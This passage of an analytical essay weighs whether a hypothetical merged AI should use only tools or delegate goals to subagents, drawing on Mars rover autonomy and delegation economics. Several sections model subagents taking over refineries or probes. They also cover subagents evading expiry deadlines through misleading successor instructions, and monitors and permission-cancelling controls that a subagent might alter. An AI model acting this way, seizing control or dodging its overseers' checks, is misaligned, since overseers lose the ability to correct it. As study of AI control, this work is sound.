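The table grows quickly when the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. If each step can turn out in k ways, and the tool needs a separate response for every possible sequence of n outcomes, the table needs k^n entries. For k = 10 and n = 6, that is

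10^6 = 1,000,000 entries,

and for twelve steps it is a trillion. The centre would have to work out all of these responses in advance, although the tool will only ever go through one of the sequences. The table also has no entry for an eleventh kind of outcome that nobody thought of.

A tool can often avoid the table by storing a method for calculating the response. NASA's newest Mars rover drives this way, and the Mars rovers are probably the best real example of how much a distant machine can do without being given a goal.

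### Driving on Mars

*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) gives the communications delay as the reason Mars rovers do so much on their own. Mars is 225 million kilometres away on average, so a signal takes about 25 minutes to get there and back. This makes steering by joystick impossible, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers for NASA. Human planners instead study images of the ground and set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They normally send a plan for a whole Martian day, or for several days over a weekend, so the signal's travel time is only a small part of the time between sets of instructions.

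Earlier rovers followed these instructions for nearly all of their distance. Spirit and Opportunity used onboard navigation for about 5% of it, according to Universe Today's *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone*. Curiosity used it for about 6.2%, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Both articles give about 90% for Perseverance, which landed in 2021.

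Perseverance's program, ENav, builds a map of the ground from pairs of images and compares possible paths across it. In the version that *MLNav* (2022) describes, it considers 14 turns on the spot, each followed by one of 11 three-metre arcs and then by another of 11, which makes

14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths.

The rover ranks possible paths by factors like travel time and roughness, then runs a slow collision check on only a handful of the best. It does this with about as much computing power as a home computer from the late 1990s.

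ENav avoids an enormous table by calculating its response to the ground in front of it, but the number of possible paths still grows exponentially with distance. A 99-metre path would consist of 33 arcs in a row, and there would be about 3 × 10^35 such paths to compare. So the program looks about 6 metres ahead, drives a little and calculates again, while waypoints from Earth keep it out of dead ends that it can't see.

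Under Karnofsky's wording, ENav would be an agent because it carries out the path it selects. It would still count as a tool under the tool-only restriction, because it has a waypoint to reach and limits on slope and slip, and it stops if it can't find a safe path. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) makes a similar point about the rover's instruments, which choose some of their own targets using preferences or decision rules that the mission supplies.

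On 19 June 2025 Perseverance drove a record 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). If it had stopped for instructions every 6 metres, it would have made 68 stops of 25 minutes each and waited 28 hours in total, even if the planners had answered instantly.

The 90% figure overstates how much the rover steers itself, though. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) breaks down about 42 kilometres of driving up to December 2025. Perseverance steered itself around obstacles for 31.9 kilometres (75%) and followed a path sent from Earth for 9.9 kilometres (23%). For most of the rest, it followed a path from Earth but would stop for obstacles. The paper also repeats the claim that over 90% of the driving was autonomous. That figure probably includes driving where the program checked the ground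 but didn't choose the path, since Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2023) wrote that the program had been used to "evaluate" 88% of the first 17.7 kilometres.

Even 75% is a large change from earlier rovers, and the rover wasn't slower when it steered itself. It averaged 93 metres an hour that way and 82 metres an hour when it followed a path from Earth. (The comparison isn't quite fair, because planners may have taken over where the ground was harder.)

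### Where the rover's rules ran out

ENav is good at finding rocks and steep slopes, but the shape of the ground doesn't show how much the wheels will slip. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) lists slip and soft soil as hazards that a height map can miss. NASA planners therefore mark sandy areas as keep-out zones.

The planners can miss these hazards too. They expected an easy climb up one slope on the way out of Jezero Crater because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The ground was so loose that many drives stopped automatically, even after the planners raised the limit on wheel slip. They then noticed exposed rocks on the northern side of the hill and got the rover there by driving it sideways and backwards. A subagent that detected the wheels slipping might have tried the northern side sooner.

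In another place, the ground had too few distinct features for the cameras. The rover measures its progress by tracking features from one image to the next, and this failed 34 times within 75 metres, ending two drives early. For the third drive, the planners switched off the usual stopping rule and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground had been firm, and they knew from the rover's design that it could still free itself after spinning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The tracking worked again after 26 metres. The three drives were spread over nine Martian days.

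At a site called Midtoya, where the wheels slipped by more than 94%, the science team gave up on reaching some interesting bedrock and chose to explore elsewhere. This was a different kind of decision, which no driving rule could have settled, because it depended on how much the bedrock was worth compared with other targets.

Learning can improve a local rule without adding a goal. *MLNav* used a learned model to rank paths and kept the original collision check. In simulations on difficult ground, this reduced the extra distance driven by 20% and the number of collision checks by 25%. A merged AI could similarly use a flexible program to make suggestions and a fixed one to reject the dangerous ones, although the fixed program would protect only against the dangers it checks for.

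### Why waiting is cheap on Mars

All of these problems delayed the mission without causing the loss of the rover. As IEEE Spectrum points out, almost nothing on Mars moves. A rover that stops on firm ground will usually have the same rocks in front of it the next day, so most of its problems meet the condition for remote control.

A Mars rover takes about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground, which is less than a signal needs to reach Earth at the average distance. It therefore has to land using programs that engineers wrote and tested beforehand. This is possible because the engineers know a great deal about what will happen in those seven minutes. A tool can work even when events move quickly, as long as somebody has foreseen the main things that could go wrong.

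Fixed rules can also work where the surroundings keep changing. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes two underwater vehicles that measured chlorophyll as they went, adjusted their movements to map drifting patches of plankton, and used the maps to decide where to take samples. But the scientists already knew they were looking for chlorophyll. One of Perseverance's instruments similarly spends longer on spots whose composition meets criteria set in advance. The same paper notes that this method doesn't test the spots the instrument passes over, so it can't show whether the criteria were right.

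Waiting would do much more harm where events are both fast and unfamiliar. A rival's probe arriving at the refinery might do something no rule covers and finish within ten minutes. The rovers provide no evidence about this case, because they face no adversary on Mars.

### A faster planner on Earth

In December 2025 JPL tried having Anthropic's Claude models do the planners' work. The models planned two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, from orbital images and slope data. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the model joined ten-metre segments into a route, then criticised and revised its own work. Before sending anything to Mars, the engineers ran the commands through a simulation that checked over 500,000 variables.

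The engineers made only minor changes to the route. One was at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, which showed up more clearly in ground-level images the model hadn't seen. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve planning time. A saving of that size seems plausible, though two short drives are a limited test and Anthropic is describing its own product.

The AI ran on Earth, so it did not reduce the delay caused by distance. If planning takes half the time between sets of instructions, halving the planning time makes the whole cycle only a third faster. A merged AI with a very fast centre could cut planning time to almost nothing, but the 25-minute delay would remain.

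JPL is also extending what the rover can do alone. By 11 October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45.22 kilometres, the longest distance driven on another world, according to *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026). It can now find its own position by comparing its images with a map made from orbit, so it can drive further before anyone has to help. This gives the rover a longer task, but scientists on Earth still decide what it should look for.

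### How far a merged AI could spread

Beren Millidge, who expected copies of an AI to diverge much as species do, estimated in July 2026 that a mind able to coordinate over minutes to hours could have a radius of roughly 1 to 10 AU. At 10 AU, it would reach a little past Saturn's orbit. The estimate follows from the speed of light and how long the mind can wait. If it could wait a whole day for a signal to travel out and back, its radius could be nearly 90 AU.

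Coordination between agents can tolerate longer signal delays than the tool-only restriction can. Parts that all hold the goal can act first and share information a few hours later, whereas a tool has to wait for instructions whenever its rules don't cover a situation. A merged AI under the restriction might be able to mine asteroids 10 AU away, because mining can tolerate the delay, but it would have to keep fast and unpredictable work much closer to the centre.

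Millidge expects beings inside an established civilisation to need little independence, because they can usually look up answers others have already found. Interstellar probes are the exception, because a probe that lands on an asteroid in a distant galaxy can't wait billions of years for a reply. It has to work problems out for itself, even if it only rediscovers what is common knowledge at home. He calls the essay speculative, but this part follows directly from the distances.

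The merged AI could send a library of solutions with the probe. The probe's makers would know the laws of physics, so only the particular combinations of rock, damage and missing parts would be new. But the number of combinations grows in the same way as the table with a million entries, and a method for calculating responses only helps within the task somebody has set.

Suppose the probe is building a first factory at the nearest star and meets 20 surprises, one after another, that its rules don't cover. Each answer would take 8.5 years to arrive, so the probe would spend 170 years waiting. A very patient AI might accept that if nothing at the site changed in the meantime. But if one of the surprises were a leak that would empty a fuel tank within a month, the answer would come more than eight years too late.

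## When handing over a goal would still pay

A subagent at the site could deal with a leaking fuel tank at once, but its goals might differ slightly from the merged AI's. Economists have studied this trade-off since 1977, when Bengt Holmström analysed a principal who lets a better-informed agent with different aims choose from a fixed set of decisions. In later models, handing the decision over is often the better choice. But some of the reasons depend on how people behave and don't carry over to a merged AI.

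### Why people delegate

Suppose the ideal setting for a furnace is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only a subagent beside the furnace can tell where. The subagent prefers to run the furnace 1 unit hotter than the merged AI would. The loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the ideal one. The centre's best guess is 5, which gives an average loss of 8.3, while leaving the choice to the subagent gives a loss of 1.

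The centre could also ask the subagent for the ideal setting and then choose for itself. But if the centre trusted exact answers, the subagent would add 1 to each. In the standard economic model of such conversations, the most the subagent can credibly report is whether the ideal is below or above 3. The centre then picks the middle of that range, which is 1.5 or 6.5. A subagent that sees an ideal of exactly 3 wants 4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is 3.1, about three times the loss from delegating. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes more generally that a principal does better to delegate to an informed agent than to communicate with it, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

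A merged AI can use a tool to take the reading, which Dessein's principal cannot do. The tool gains nothing from a hotter furnace, so the centre can believe its report and choose the ideal setting. The loss is then zero, provided the reading is up to date.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) argue that delegating a decision can encourage a subordinate to put in more effort. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss who hasn't had time to study the options will approve whatever a subordinate proposes if their aims are close enough, so the subordinate has real authority. If the boss does study the options, she may overrule the subordinate, and that prospect gives the subordinate less reason to look for good projects.

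Leaving out the cost of the effort, a boss who keeps the decision expects

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B

and a boss who delegates it expects

e·α·B + (1 − e)·E·B.

B is the value to the boss of her favourite project, and α is the share of that value she gets on average from the subordinate's favourite. E is the chance that the boss finds out what the projects are worth, and e is the chance that the subordinate does. Take B = 100 and α = 0.8. If the boss keeps the decision, with E = 0.5 and e = 0.4, she gets 66 on average. If she delegates it, and this raises e to 0.9 and lowers E to 0.3, she gets 75.

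A tool investigates whatever its task specifies, whether or not the centre might overrule it. If E and e don't depend on who decides, the centre gains E·e·(1 − α)·B by keeping the decision, which is 5.4 when E = 0.3 and e = 0.9. This gain can't be negative, so in this model a merged AI is never better off giving up the right to decide.

A third argument applies better to a merged AI, because it doesn't rely on anyone lying or slacking. In *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein start from settings where delegation can at best match central decisions, then limit how many contingencies a contract can cover. A delegate can respond to details the contract leaves out, and this flexibility is sometimes worth more than the control the principal loses. A fixed local rule has the same weakness as a short contract, since it covers only the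 cases somebody listed.

### Three ways to run a distant furnace

A small model shows how delay, unforeseen cases and bias weigh against each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. A furnace 10 AU from the centre needs its setting changed as the ore changes, and the loss is again the square of the miss. The merged AI can run it in three ways, with these average losses per decision:

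- remote control: σ²T
- a fixed local rule: q·L
- a subagent: b²

The ideal setting drifts at random, with variance σ² per hour. The changes are independent, so the expected squared change after T hours is σ²T. Under remote control, T is the round-trip delay, because each command is based on a reading that is T hours old when the command arrives. The fixed local rule handles every foreseen case correctly, but with probability q an unforeseen case arises and the loss is L. The subagent sees everything immediately, but its setting is always off by its bias, b.

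With σ² = 1, b = 1 and L = 100, the losses are as follows.

| Delegate | 1 AU, q = 0.05 | 10 AU, q = 0.05 | 10 AU, q = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | 0.28 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Fixed local rule | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Subagent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 10 AU, the subagent does better than the tool with a fixed local rule if more than one case in a hundred is unforeseen. The two do equally well at that share, which is given by q = b²/L. Remote control does better than the subagent when a signal's round trip takes less than an hour, which means within about 3.6 AU.

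The result is sensitive to the bias, b, because the loss rises with its square. If b were 2, the subagent would lose 4, and remote control would be the best choice at 10 AU with q = 0.05. Bias may also grow. A subagent whose bias starts at 1 and grows by 0.1 a year does worse than remote control after about seven years.

L depends on what the tool does when its rules don't cover a situation. A tool that can stop safely and wait, as a Mars rover usually can, might lose only 10. The fixed local rule would then lose 0.5 even with q = 0.05, so there would be no reason to hand over the goal. A subagent is therefore worth using only where surprises are common, waiting them out loses a lot, and the distance is too great for remote control.

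The model favors the subagent by assuming that the subagent handles every unforeseen case perfectly, apart from its bias. It also assumes that the worst a subagent can do is choose slightly wrong settings.

### Losing control for good

A subagent might instead take control of the refinery and never give it back. To include this, add a term for the probability of a takeover per decision, p, times the loss it causes, K. The subagent's loss becomes

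b² + p·K.

Suppose the subagent makes one decision an hour for 57 years, or about 500,000 decisions, and a perfect decision is worth 20 units. The refinery is then worth 10 million units over its life. A subagent that seized it might build machines there and seize other sites too, so let K be 10 billion units, the value of a thousand refineries. The table gives results at 10 AU with q = 0.05, where remote control loses 2.8.

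| Chance of a takeover during the refinery's life | p·K | Subagent's total loss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200,000 | 0.1 | 1.1 | Subagent |
| 1 in 11,000 | 1.8 | 2.8 | About equal |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 11 | Remote control |

If the chance of a takeover is 1 in 2,000, the merged AI should accept a large drop in capability to avoid it. A loyal subagent produces 19 units per decision, but the risk lowers the expected value to 9. Tools that produce only 10 units would be better, even though the subagent would produce almost twice as much in nearly every case. If the chance were 1 in 200,000, giving up that much capability would be a serious mistake.

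The decision therefore depends on a probability that would be very hard to measure. If n independent trials produce no takeover, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of a takeover in each trial is below 3/n. To show that it is below 1 in 11,000, the merged AI would need to run about 33,000 refineries for 57 years each without a takeover. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. But copies of one subagent could share a flaw, and a subagent that aimed to take over its refinery might behave well until it could succeed.

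Tools need a term of this kind too, since a learned optimiser or a loop of connected tools could end up outside the centre's control. If the tools were as likely as the subagent to cause a takeover, the terms would cancel and the subagent would come out ahead by 1 to 2.8, as before. The restriction helps only to the extent that tools are less likely than the subagent to cause a takeover.

The merged AI also cannot settle the matter by raising K until any subagent looks unacceptable, however unlikely a takeover is. Waiting can cause permanent losses too, for example if the tank leak destroys the only factory at a star or a rival reaches the asteroid first. Those losses belong in L and would also be very large.

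### How much alignment is enough

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study the same decision more generally in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They compare delegates by the accuracy of their beliefs, how closely their values match the principal's, and their reach, meaning the acts available to them and the problems they get to decide.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get 0. Opening it is worth 2 on average. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides for her. If he shared her values, this would raise her average from 2 to 2.33. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability, so he opens it too often or not often enough. The difference in values lowers her average by 0.42, to 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

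In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and differ only in reach. Alice has access to three gambles, and Bob can take two more that are better than any of hers. She averages 0.67 per gamble and he averages 1.9, so she would do better to delegate even if he kept 1 unit for himself. A subagent at 10 AU has this kind of advantage, because it can act on a leak that the centre would hear about too late. But Herrmann and colleagues point out that greater reach can also give a delegate much worse options. For example, the machines that let a subagent repair a tank might also let it take over the site.

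Their main result is that trusting a delegate with every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment, while delegating a particular kind of decision requires much less. To trust the delegate with every decision, a principal who learned its beliefs and values would have to agree with its ranking of any two acts. In their example of narrower delegation, a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely consults a forecaster who always gives 60% or 40%. She believes the forecaster is underconfident, and that it will certainly rain after a forecast of 60% and certainly stay dry after a forecast of 40%. She expects to do no worse by letting this forecaster accept or reject a simple bet on rain, even though she disagrees with both percentages.

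For the merged AI, "keep the refinery running by whatever means" comes close to the first kind of delegation, because it could lead to decisions about almost anything. "Choose the furnace temperature" is closer to the bet on rain. A moderately biased subagent could be acceptable for choosing the temperature but dangerous if given the goal of keeping the refinery running.

Herrmann and colleagues' sum has no separate term for permanent loss. It could include a takeover as one very bad payoff, but much of the harm in a takeover is that the principal loses all its later decisions, and they leave sequences of decisions to later work. They suggest that a principal could use repeated trials to learn when delegation is worthwhile, but note that this works less well as the stakes rise. The 33,000 refineries are an extreme case of that problem.

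### Limits on what a subagent may choose

A merged AI can give a subagent limited freedom instead of choosing between a tool and a completely free subagent. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, analyse a principal who commits in advance to a set of permitted decisions and lets a biased agent pick from it. When the principal's and agent's preferences are similar enough, the best set is a single interval, such as every setting up to some maximum.

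Suppose the furnace's ideal setting again ranges from 0 to 10, but the subagent prefers to run it 3 units too hot. If the subagent has a free choice, the merged AI loses 9, which is worse than the 8.3 it would lose by guessing. With a cap at 7, the subagent still overshoots by 3 when the ideal is below 4 but otherwise chooses 7, and the average loss drops to 5.4. A cap can therefore make a subagent useful when it would otherwise be worse than guessing. But the furnace can then never run above 7, even in an emergency that calls for 9 or 10.

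Limits on resources lower the other term by making a takeover less harmful. If the subagent could seize only its own refinery and never use it against other sites, K would fall from 10 billion to 10 million. Even a 1 in 2,000 chance of a takeover would then add only 0.01 to the average loss. This is probably the most useful limit, because it helps even when nobody knows how likely a takeover is. But the subagent could no longer borrow a machine from the next site or build more of its own, which is part of what made it better than a tool. The limit also has to hold against several subagents acting together, since a thousand copies that each control one refinery could bring K back to 10 billion if they coordinated.

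Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a set of limits that resemble a contract. Their distinction between atomic execution and open-ended delegation is roughly the one between tools and subagents. For high-stakes work, a delegate's permissions would last only as long as its task. If it passed part of the work on, it could grant only the permissions needed for that part. Delegates with little record of reliability would face caps on the value of each transaction. (A merged AI would want a cap on the total as well, since a subagent could otherwise make a thousand small transactions.)

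They also want the delegator to check that it can verify a result before it delegates the work. If it can't, it should keep dividing the job until it can verify every piece. This moves a merged AI back towards tools, because a weld is much easier to inspect than a judgement about whether to abandon a site. The decisions for which a subagent would be most valuable, such as what to do about unexpected ice, may never pass the check.

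Some of these limits weaken with distance. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically cancelling a delegate's permissions if its reputation drops suddenly or a monitor flags suspicious behaviour. A centre 10 AU away would learn of the behaviour 1.4 hours late, and its cancellation would take another 1.4 hours to arrive. The monitor and the software that cancels permissions would therefore have to be at the refinery, and they would have to be tools the subagent couldn't alter. The limits would then depend on some of the same engineering as the tool-only restriction.

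### Letting the subagent act and correcting it later

A subagent could also act without permission while the centre kept the right to stop it afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Stopping a project already under way causes some loss, so the principal steps in only when leaving it alone would do more harm. They compare this intervention to the impeachment of a president or the takeover of a badly run company.

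This arrangement would suit much of the refinery's work. If the subagent moves a wall thirty metres, the centre learns about it 1.4 hours later and can usually accept the result. If moving the wall back costs 50 units, the centre won't correct a mistake that costs less than that, which lets the merged AI work faster.

The centre's power to overrule a subagent doesn't help with a takeover, because once the subagent has permanent control, the centre can no longer overrule it. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the main things to consider before delegating, and they would require stricter controls for irreversible work. Aghion and Tirole observe a similar division in human firms, where divisions often decide about purchasing and short-term investment, while headquarters has traditionally kept long-term investment and decisions that affect the whole firm.

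Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A merged AI might want a veto on irreversible actions, because a subagent that intends a takeover has an extreme conflict of interest. But a veto at 10 AU means waiting 2.8 hours for each approval, and an irreversible action may be urgent, such as venting a tank before it explodes.

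### Expiry dates and short horizons

The centre can limit a subagent's time as well as its powers. Suppose it gives the refinery to a subagent for 90 days, after which a fresh copy replaces it. Bias that grows with experience has only 90 days to grow. The subagent also has less time to prepare a takeover, but what it has learned about the site is lost unless it leaves a record. If the next copy learns from that record, some of the bias may return too.

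It matters whether the expiry date applies to the subagent's permission or to its goal. A subagent that wants as much nickel as possible forever, but has permission to work for only 90 days, has a reason to get around the deadline. It could leave misleading instructions for its successor or build machines that keep running. A subagent that cares only about nickel produced in the next 90 days has no such reason, although it could still do a lot of damage to the site in that time.

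The subagent will also neglect work whose benefits come after its term ends. Suppose repairing the furnace lining costs 10 units now and prevents 1 unit of damage a day, starting in 30 days. With 90 days left, the repair prevents 60 units of damage and is worth doing. With fewer than 40 days left, it prevents less than 10 units before the term ends, so the subagent won't repair the lining in the last 40 days of each 90-day term. The centre could include the condition of the lining in the goal, but then it would again have to measure the damage.

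*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) models a long-lived principal who deals with a series of short-lived agents. The best arrangements in the model include central control and threshold delegation, which gives agents discretion only up to a limit. Threshold delegation is best when biases are small. So regularly replacing the delegate doesn't remove the need to limit what it may decide, at least for the model's human-like agents.

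Training can shorten the horizon further by rewarding each step only for its immediate results. A subagent trained this way wouldn't buy batteries to protect next month's output from the centre's power cuts, because it would gain nothing from that output. It wouldn't repair the lining either, for the same reason. The centre could add its own estimate of each step's long-term value to the reward, so that the subagent learned to repair the lining because the centre approved of repairs. The centre then still makes the long-term judgements, and the subagent won't discover a long plan that the centre hadn't thought of. This loses some capability but also excludes the most dangerous long plans.

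However, training for a short horizon doesn't guarantee a short-term objective, because a learned optimiser with a longer-term objective could perform just as well in training. Expiry dates and resource limits are therefore useful even for a subagent whose objective seems to extend only to the next hour.

### Body cells and germ cells

Most of these limits make a subagent less useful where the merged AI needs one most. Millidge's picture of a future civilisation suggests instead using specialised parts near the centre and self-sufficient agents only at the frontier.

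He compares the problems a civilisation has solved to a sphere. New work happens at the surface, while anyone can look up the answers to the problems inside. Doubling the radius multiplies the surface by four and the volume by eight, so as the sphere grows, a larger share of all problems already have answers. In the furnace model, this lowers q. If a library of solved problems cuts q from 0.05 to 0.005, a fixed local rule does better than the subagent. Maintaining the library offsets some of this gain, because stored answers become harder to find and use as formats and concepts change. Many websites from the 1990s no longer work for this reason.

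Parts that can rely on such a library can specialise, and then they depend on the whole. A liver cell can't live or reproduce by itself, but the body it belongs to is self-sufficient. Millidge argues that self-sufficient agency moves upwards rather than disappearing, from the cell to the body and perhaps from separate minds to a much larger one. He compares interstellar probes to germ cells (eggs and sperm) because each carries what it needs to start again somewhere else.

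Millidge starts from many partly separate minds, which may keep some goals of their own, rather than from one merged AI. But a merged AI could copy the arrangement by using tools wherever the round-trip delay is short or the problems are familiar, and handing over a goal only to its probes.

This would greatly reduce the number of subagents. Suppose each subagent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging and permanently taking control of its surroundings. With 10,000 subagents, at least one takeover is almost certain. If the merged AI uses tools for all but ten probes, the chance falls to about 1%, not counting any takeovers by tools. On these figures, the mix keeps most of the benefit of the restriction.

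The remaining subagents are the most dangerous kind, though. A probe must be able to mine, build, learn, defend itself and probably copy itself, so few of the limits on resources can apply. It also works for years beyond the reach of correction. The comparison with germ cells is less reassuring than it seems, because a harmful mutation in an egg can pass to every cell of the child, while one in a liver cell normally dies with the body. Likewise, if a probe's goal has diverged, everything it builds may serve the wrong goal, including tools that work perfectly.

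The 1% figure also holds only if the probes don't send out more probes. If each of the ten sends ten, and each of those sends ten more, there are 1,110 probes, and the chance of at least one takeover rises to about 67%. Even a loyal probe would become the centre of its own colony, with its own tools and a copy of the goal, so the merged AI would have turned back into several agents. The merged AI could keep the number at ten by ordering its probes not to reproduce. But at interstellar distances it would have to rely on each probe to obey, and a probe whose goal had diverged might have no reason to.

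## Whether competition would wear the restriction away

A merged AI that could choose freely might use tools for most of its work and keep subagents for a few distant jobs, but competition might take away that choice. A rival that uses subagents could outgrow it, and the parts of it that act most freely could end up with most of the work. A merged AI with no rivals would face only the competition among its own parts.

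### A merged AI with no rivals

The tool-only restriction reduces what such an AI produces, but nobody overtakes it. In the Irrationality Game thread, one commenter suggested that a singleton might accept the loss to avoid breaking up into competitors. Say that a restricted AI produces 80 units of value for certain, while an unrestricted one produces 100 if it stays whole and 10 if its subagents break away and fight over the resources. The two do equally well when

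80 = 100(1 − p) + 10p

where p is the chance of a break-up. That gives p ≈ 0.22, so the restriction is worth keeping if a break-up is likelier than about one in five.

Speed also matters less without a rival. If the AI expects to run its telescopes for ten billion years, starting a thousand years late loses a ten-millionth of that time.

However, having no rivals also removes a reason to be careful. Beren Millidge argued in a December 2025 talk that slack mostly produces drift, because most ways of moving away from a well-adapted state are bad. Millidge was talking about evolution and values, not delegation, but an AI without rivals also has a lot of slack. Although nobody would force it to relax the restriction, it wouldn't lose ground to a competitor if it did so carelessly.

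### Why rivals might force the change

Gwern calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", because people who use agents can beat people who use tools at both thinking and acting. On acting, he argues that buyers want results. A driver would rather be at the destination than have good directions to it, and an investor would rather have the profit than the advice. YouTube, for example, replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that learned by trial and error which videos to show.

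As programs get faster, the delay from a human check matters more, so the owner may eventually do better with an automatic checker that is worse in many ways but much faster. Gwern also points to the Pentagon, which had insisted that a human would always make the decision to fire. By 2019 its white papers discussed autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards.

He accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, and worries about correlated failures, such as somebody hacking a whole fleet of drones, may slow the change. But he expects the pressure to remain and people to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse.

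Much of this concerns a person who buys a tool and has to act on its advice. Outsiders deal with a merged AI as a whole system, which already acts for itself. A customer buying its nickel gets the same metal whether a tool or a subagent ran the furnace. So the restriction puts the merged AI at a disadvantage only if it makes the nickel slower or more expensive to produce.

Wei Dai argued that an agent that rewrites itself would improve faster than an ecosystem of services with the same resources, because it wouldn't have agency costs while researching how to improve. He was answering Drexler, who had argued that such agents would no longer be useful in a world that already had superintelligent services. Rohin Shah replied that he had never found Drexler's point very convincing, and that for him the main argument for services was that they seemed easier to build.

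Dai's argument is weaker against a merged AI than against Drexler's economy of services. He had in mind agency costs between services that developers have optimised for different tasks. A merged AI that uses only tools may have some of those costs, but one process still has the goal and directs the research. The dangerous rival would be an AI whose subagents are copies that stay faithful. But if copies do stay faithful, the merged AI doesn't need the restriction and can drop it, and if they drift, the rival has agency costs too.

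### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, examined how competition would affect software copies of human brains. He defined a superorganism as a group of related copies, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. Such a group could save a worker's state at its most productive moment, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks under an hour. The group could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

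Deletion would protect the group's values too, since each copy would have little time to drift.

In a free market, owners would keep making copies until a copy's wage only just covered the rent of its hardware. If both were 100 units, a lineage that earned 105 could bid the rent up to 104, and copies that still earned 100 could not pay it. So even a modest advantage could be decisive. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that banned superorganisms would soon fall far behind one that allowed them. Shulman expected countries with bans to drop them or lose influence, unless some form of global governance could control the competition.

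This supports only part of Gwern's conclusion. Competition in Shulman's model favours subagents over tools, because a copy that shares the group's aims and chooses its own means is a subagent. But it favours short-lived, loyal subagents, which are much closer to tools than the refinery keeper is.

Tools would also match superorganisms in war. Shulman imagines a first strike that would destroy the enemy but kill 90% of the attacker's members. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism would routinely replace the members it lost. A merged AI made of tools would have no parts that minded the losses either. An enemy also couldn't bribe its tools, because they would have no goals of their own, though a rival's subagents might.

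In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that keeping values the same across a large system could take a lot of resources. Successful species and organisations often get strong loyalty in small groups, but much less in large ones. Using short-lived copies of a single version would also reduce innovation, because there may be no easy way to combine what different copies have learned. The version that is best on average might be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson thought property rights and contracts could provide most of the gains from coordination with fewer resources. He expected somewhat larger organisations, not one that covered a whole civilisation.

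If Hanson is right, a merged AI would be under pressure to let its parts specialise and adapt, and divergence tends to start that way. Tools avoid some of this difficulty because a welding program and a furnace controller can both improve without anyone having to combine them in one mind. Tools would still adapt more slowly than specialists that could change their own methods.

A rival doesn't need perfect loyalty from its subagents, though. A comment under *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* pointed out that a very large organisation can tolerate rebels if they are too few or too weak to threaten it. Subagents are worth using if the rival gains more from them than it loses to the ones that diverge.

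### How a lead grows

Let a merged AI and its rival start at the same size, and let the restriction slow the merged AI's growth by a share c. When the rival has doubled n times, the merged AI has doubled (1 − c)n times, so the rival is larger by a factor of

2^n / 2^((1 − c)n) = 2^(cn).

With c = 0.1, the rival is twice as large after its tenth doubling and about 1,000 times as large after its hundredth.

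| Growth lost to the restriction | Rival's lead after 10 doublings | After 40 doublings | After 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.07 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 2 times | 16 times | 1,024 times |
| 50% | 32 times | 1 million times | 10^15 times |

A merged AI that always grew more slowly than its rival would become an ever smaller fraction of the rival's size. If it instead started at the same size, stopped for one doubling period, and then grew as fast as the rival, it would stay at half the rival's size.

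The rival's subagents may diverge and slow its growth as well. If monitoring and quarrels lower its growth rate by 10%, the two AIs stay level. Alternatively, the rival may keep growing at the full rate but lose a share s of everything it owns during each doubling period, because some subagents take what they control and leave. It then grows by a factor of 2(1 − s) per period, while the merged AI grows by 2^0.9, or about 1.87. They break even at

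s = 1 − 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.067.

So a rival that loses more than 6.7% of its possessions per doubling does worse than the merged AI.

This is less comforting than it looks, because the lost subagents keep growing. At the break-even point, after a hundred doublings, the rival and the merged AI are the same size. If the subagents that left grow at the full rate, they and everything they have built are by then about 1,000 times as large as either. The rival has gained nothing from dropping the restriction, and the merged AI still has to coexist with those subagents and what they have built.

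Divergence could also lead a rival's subagents to destroy it all at once. If the chance of this is 6.7% per doubling, the rival has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving a hundred doublings. A merged AI that cares about its own goal has good reason to avoid that gamble. But if 1,000 rivals take it independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one survives, and any survivor would be 1,000 times the merged AI's size.

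### Whether being smaller matters

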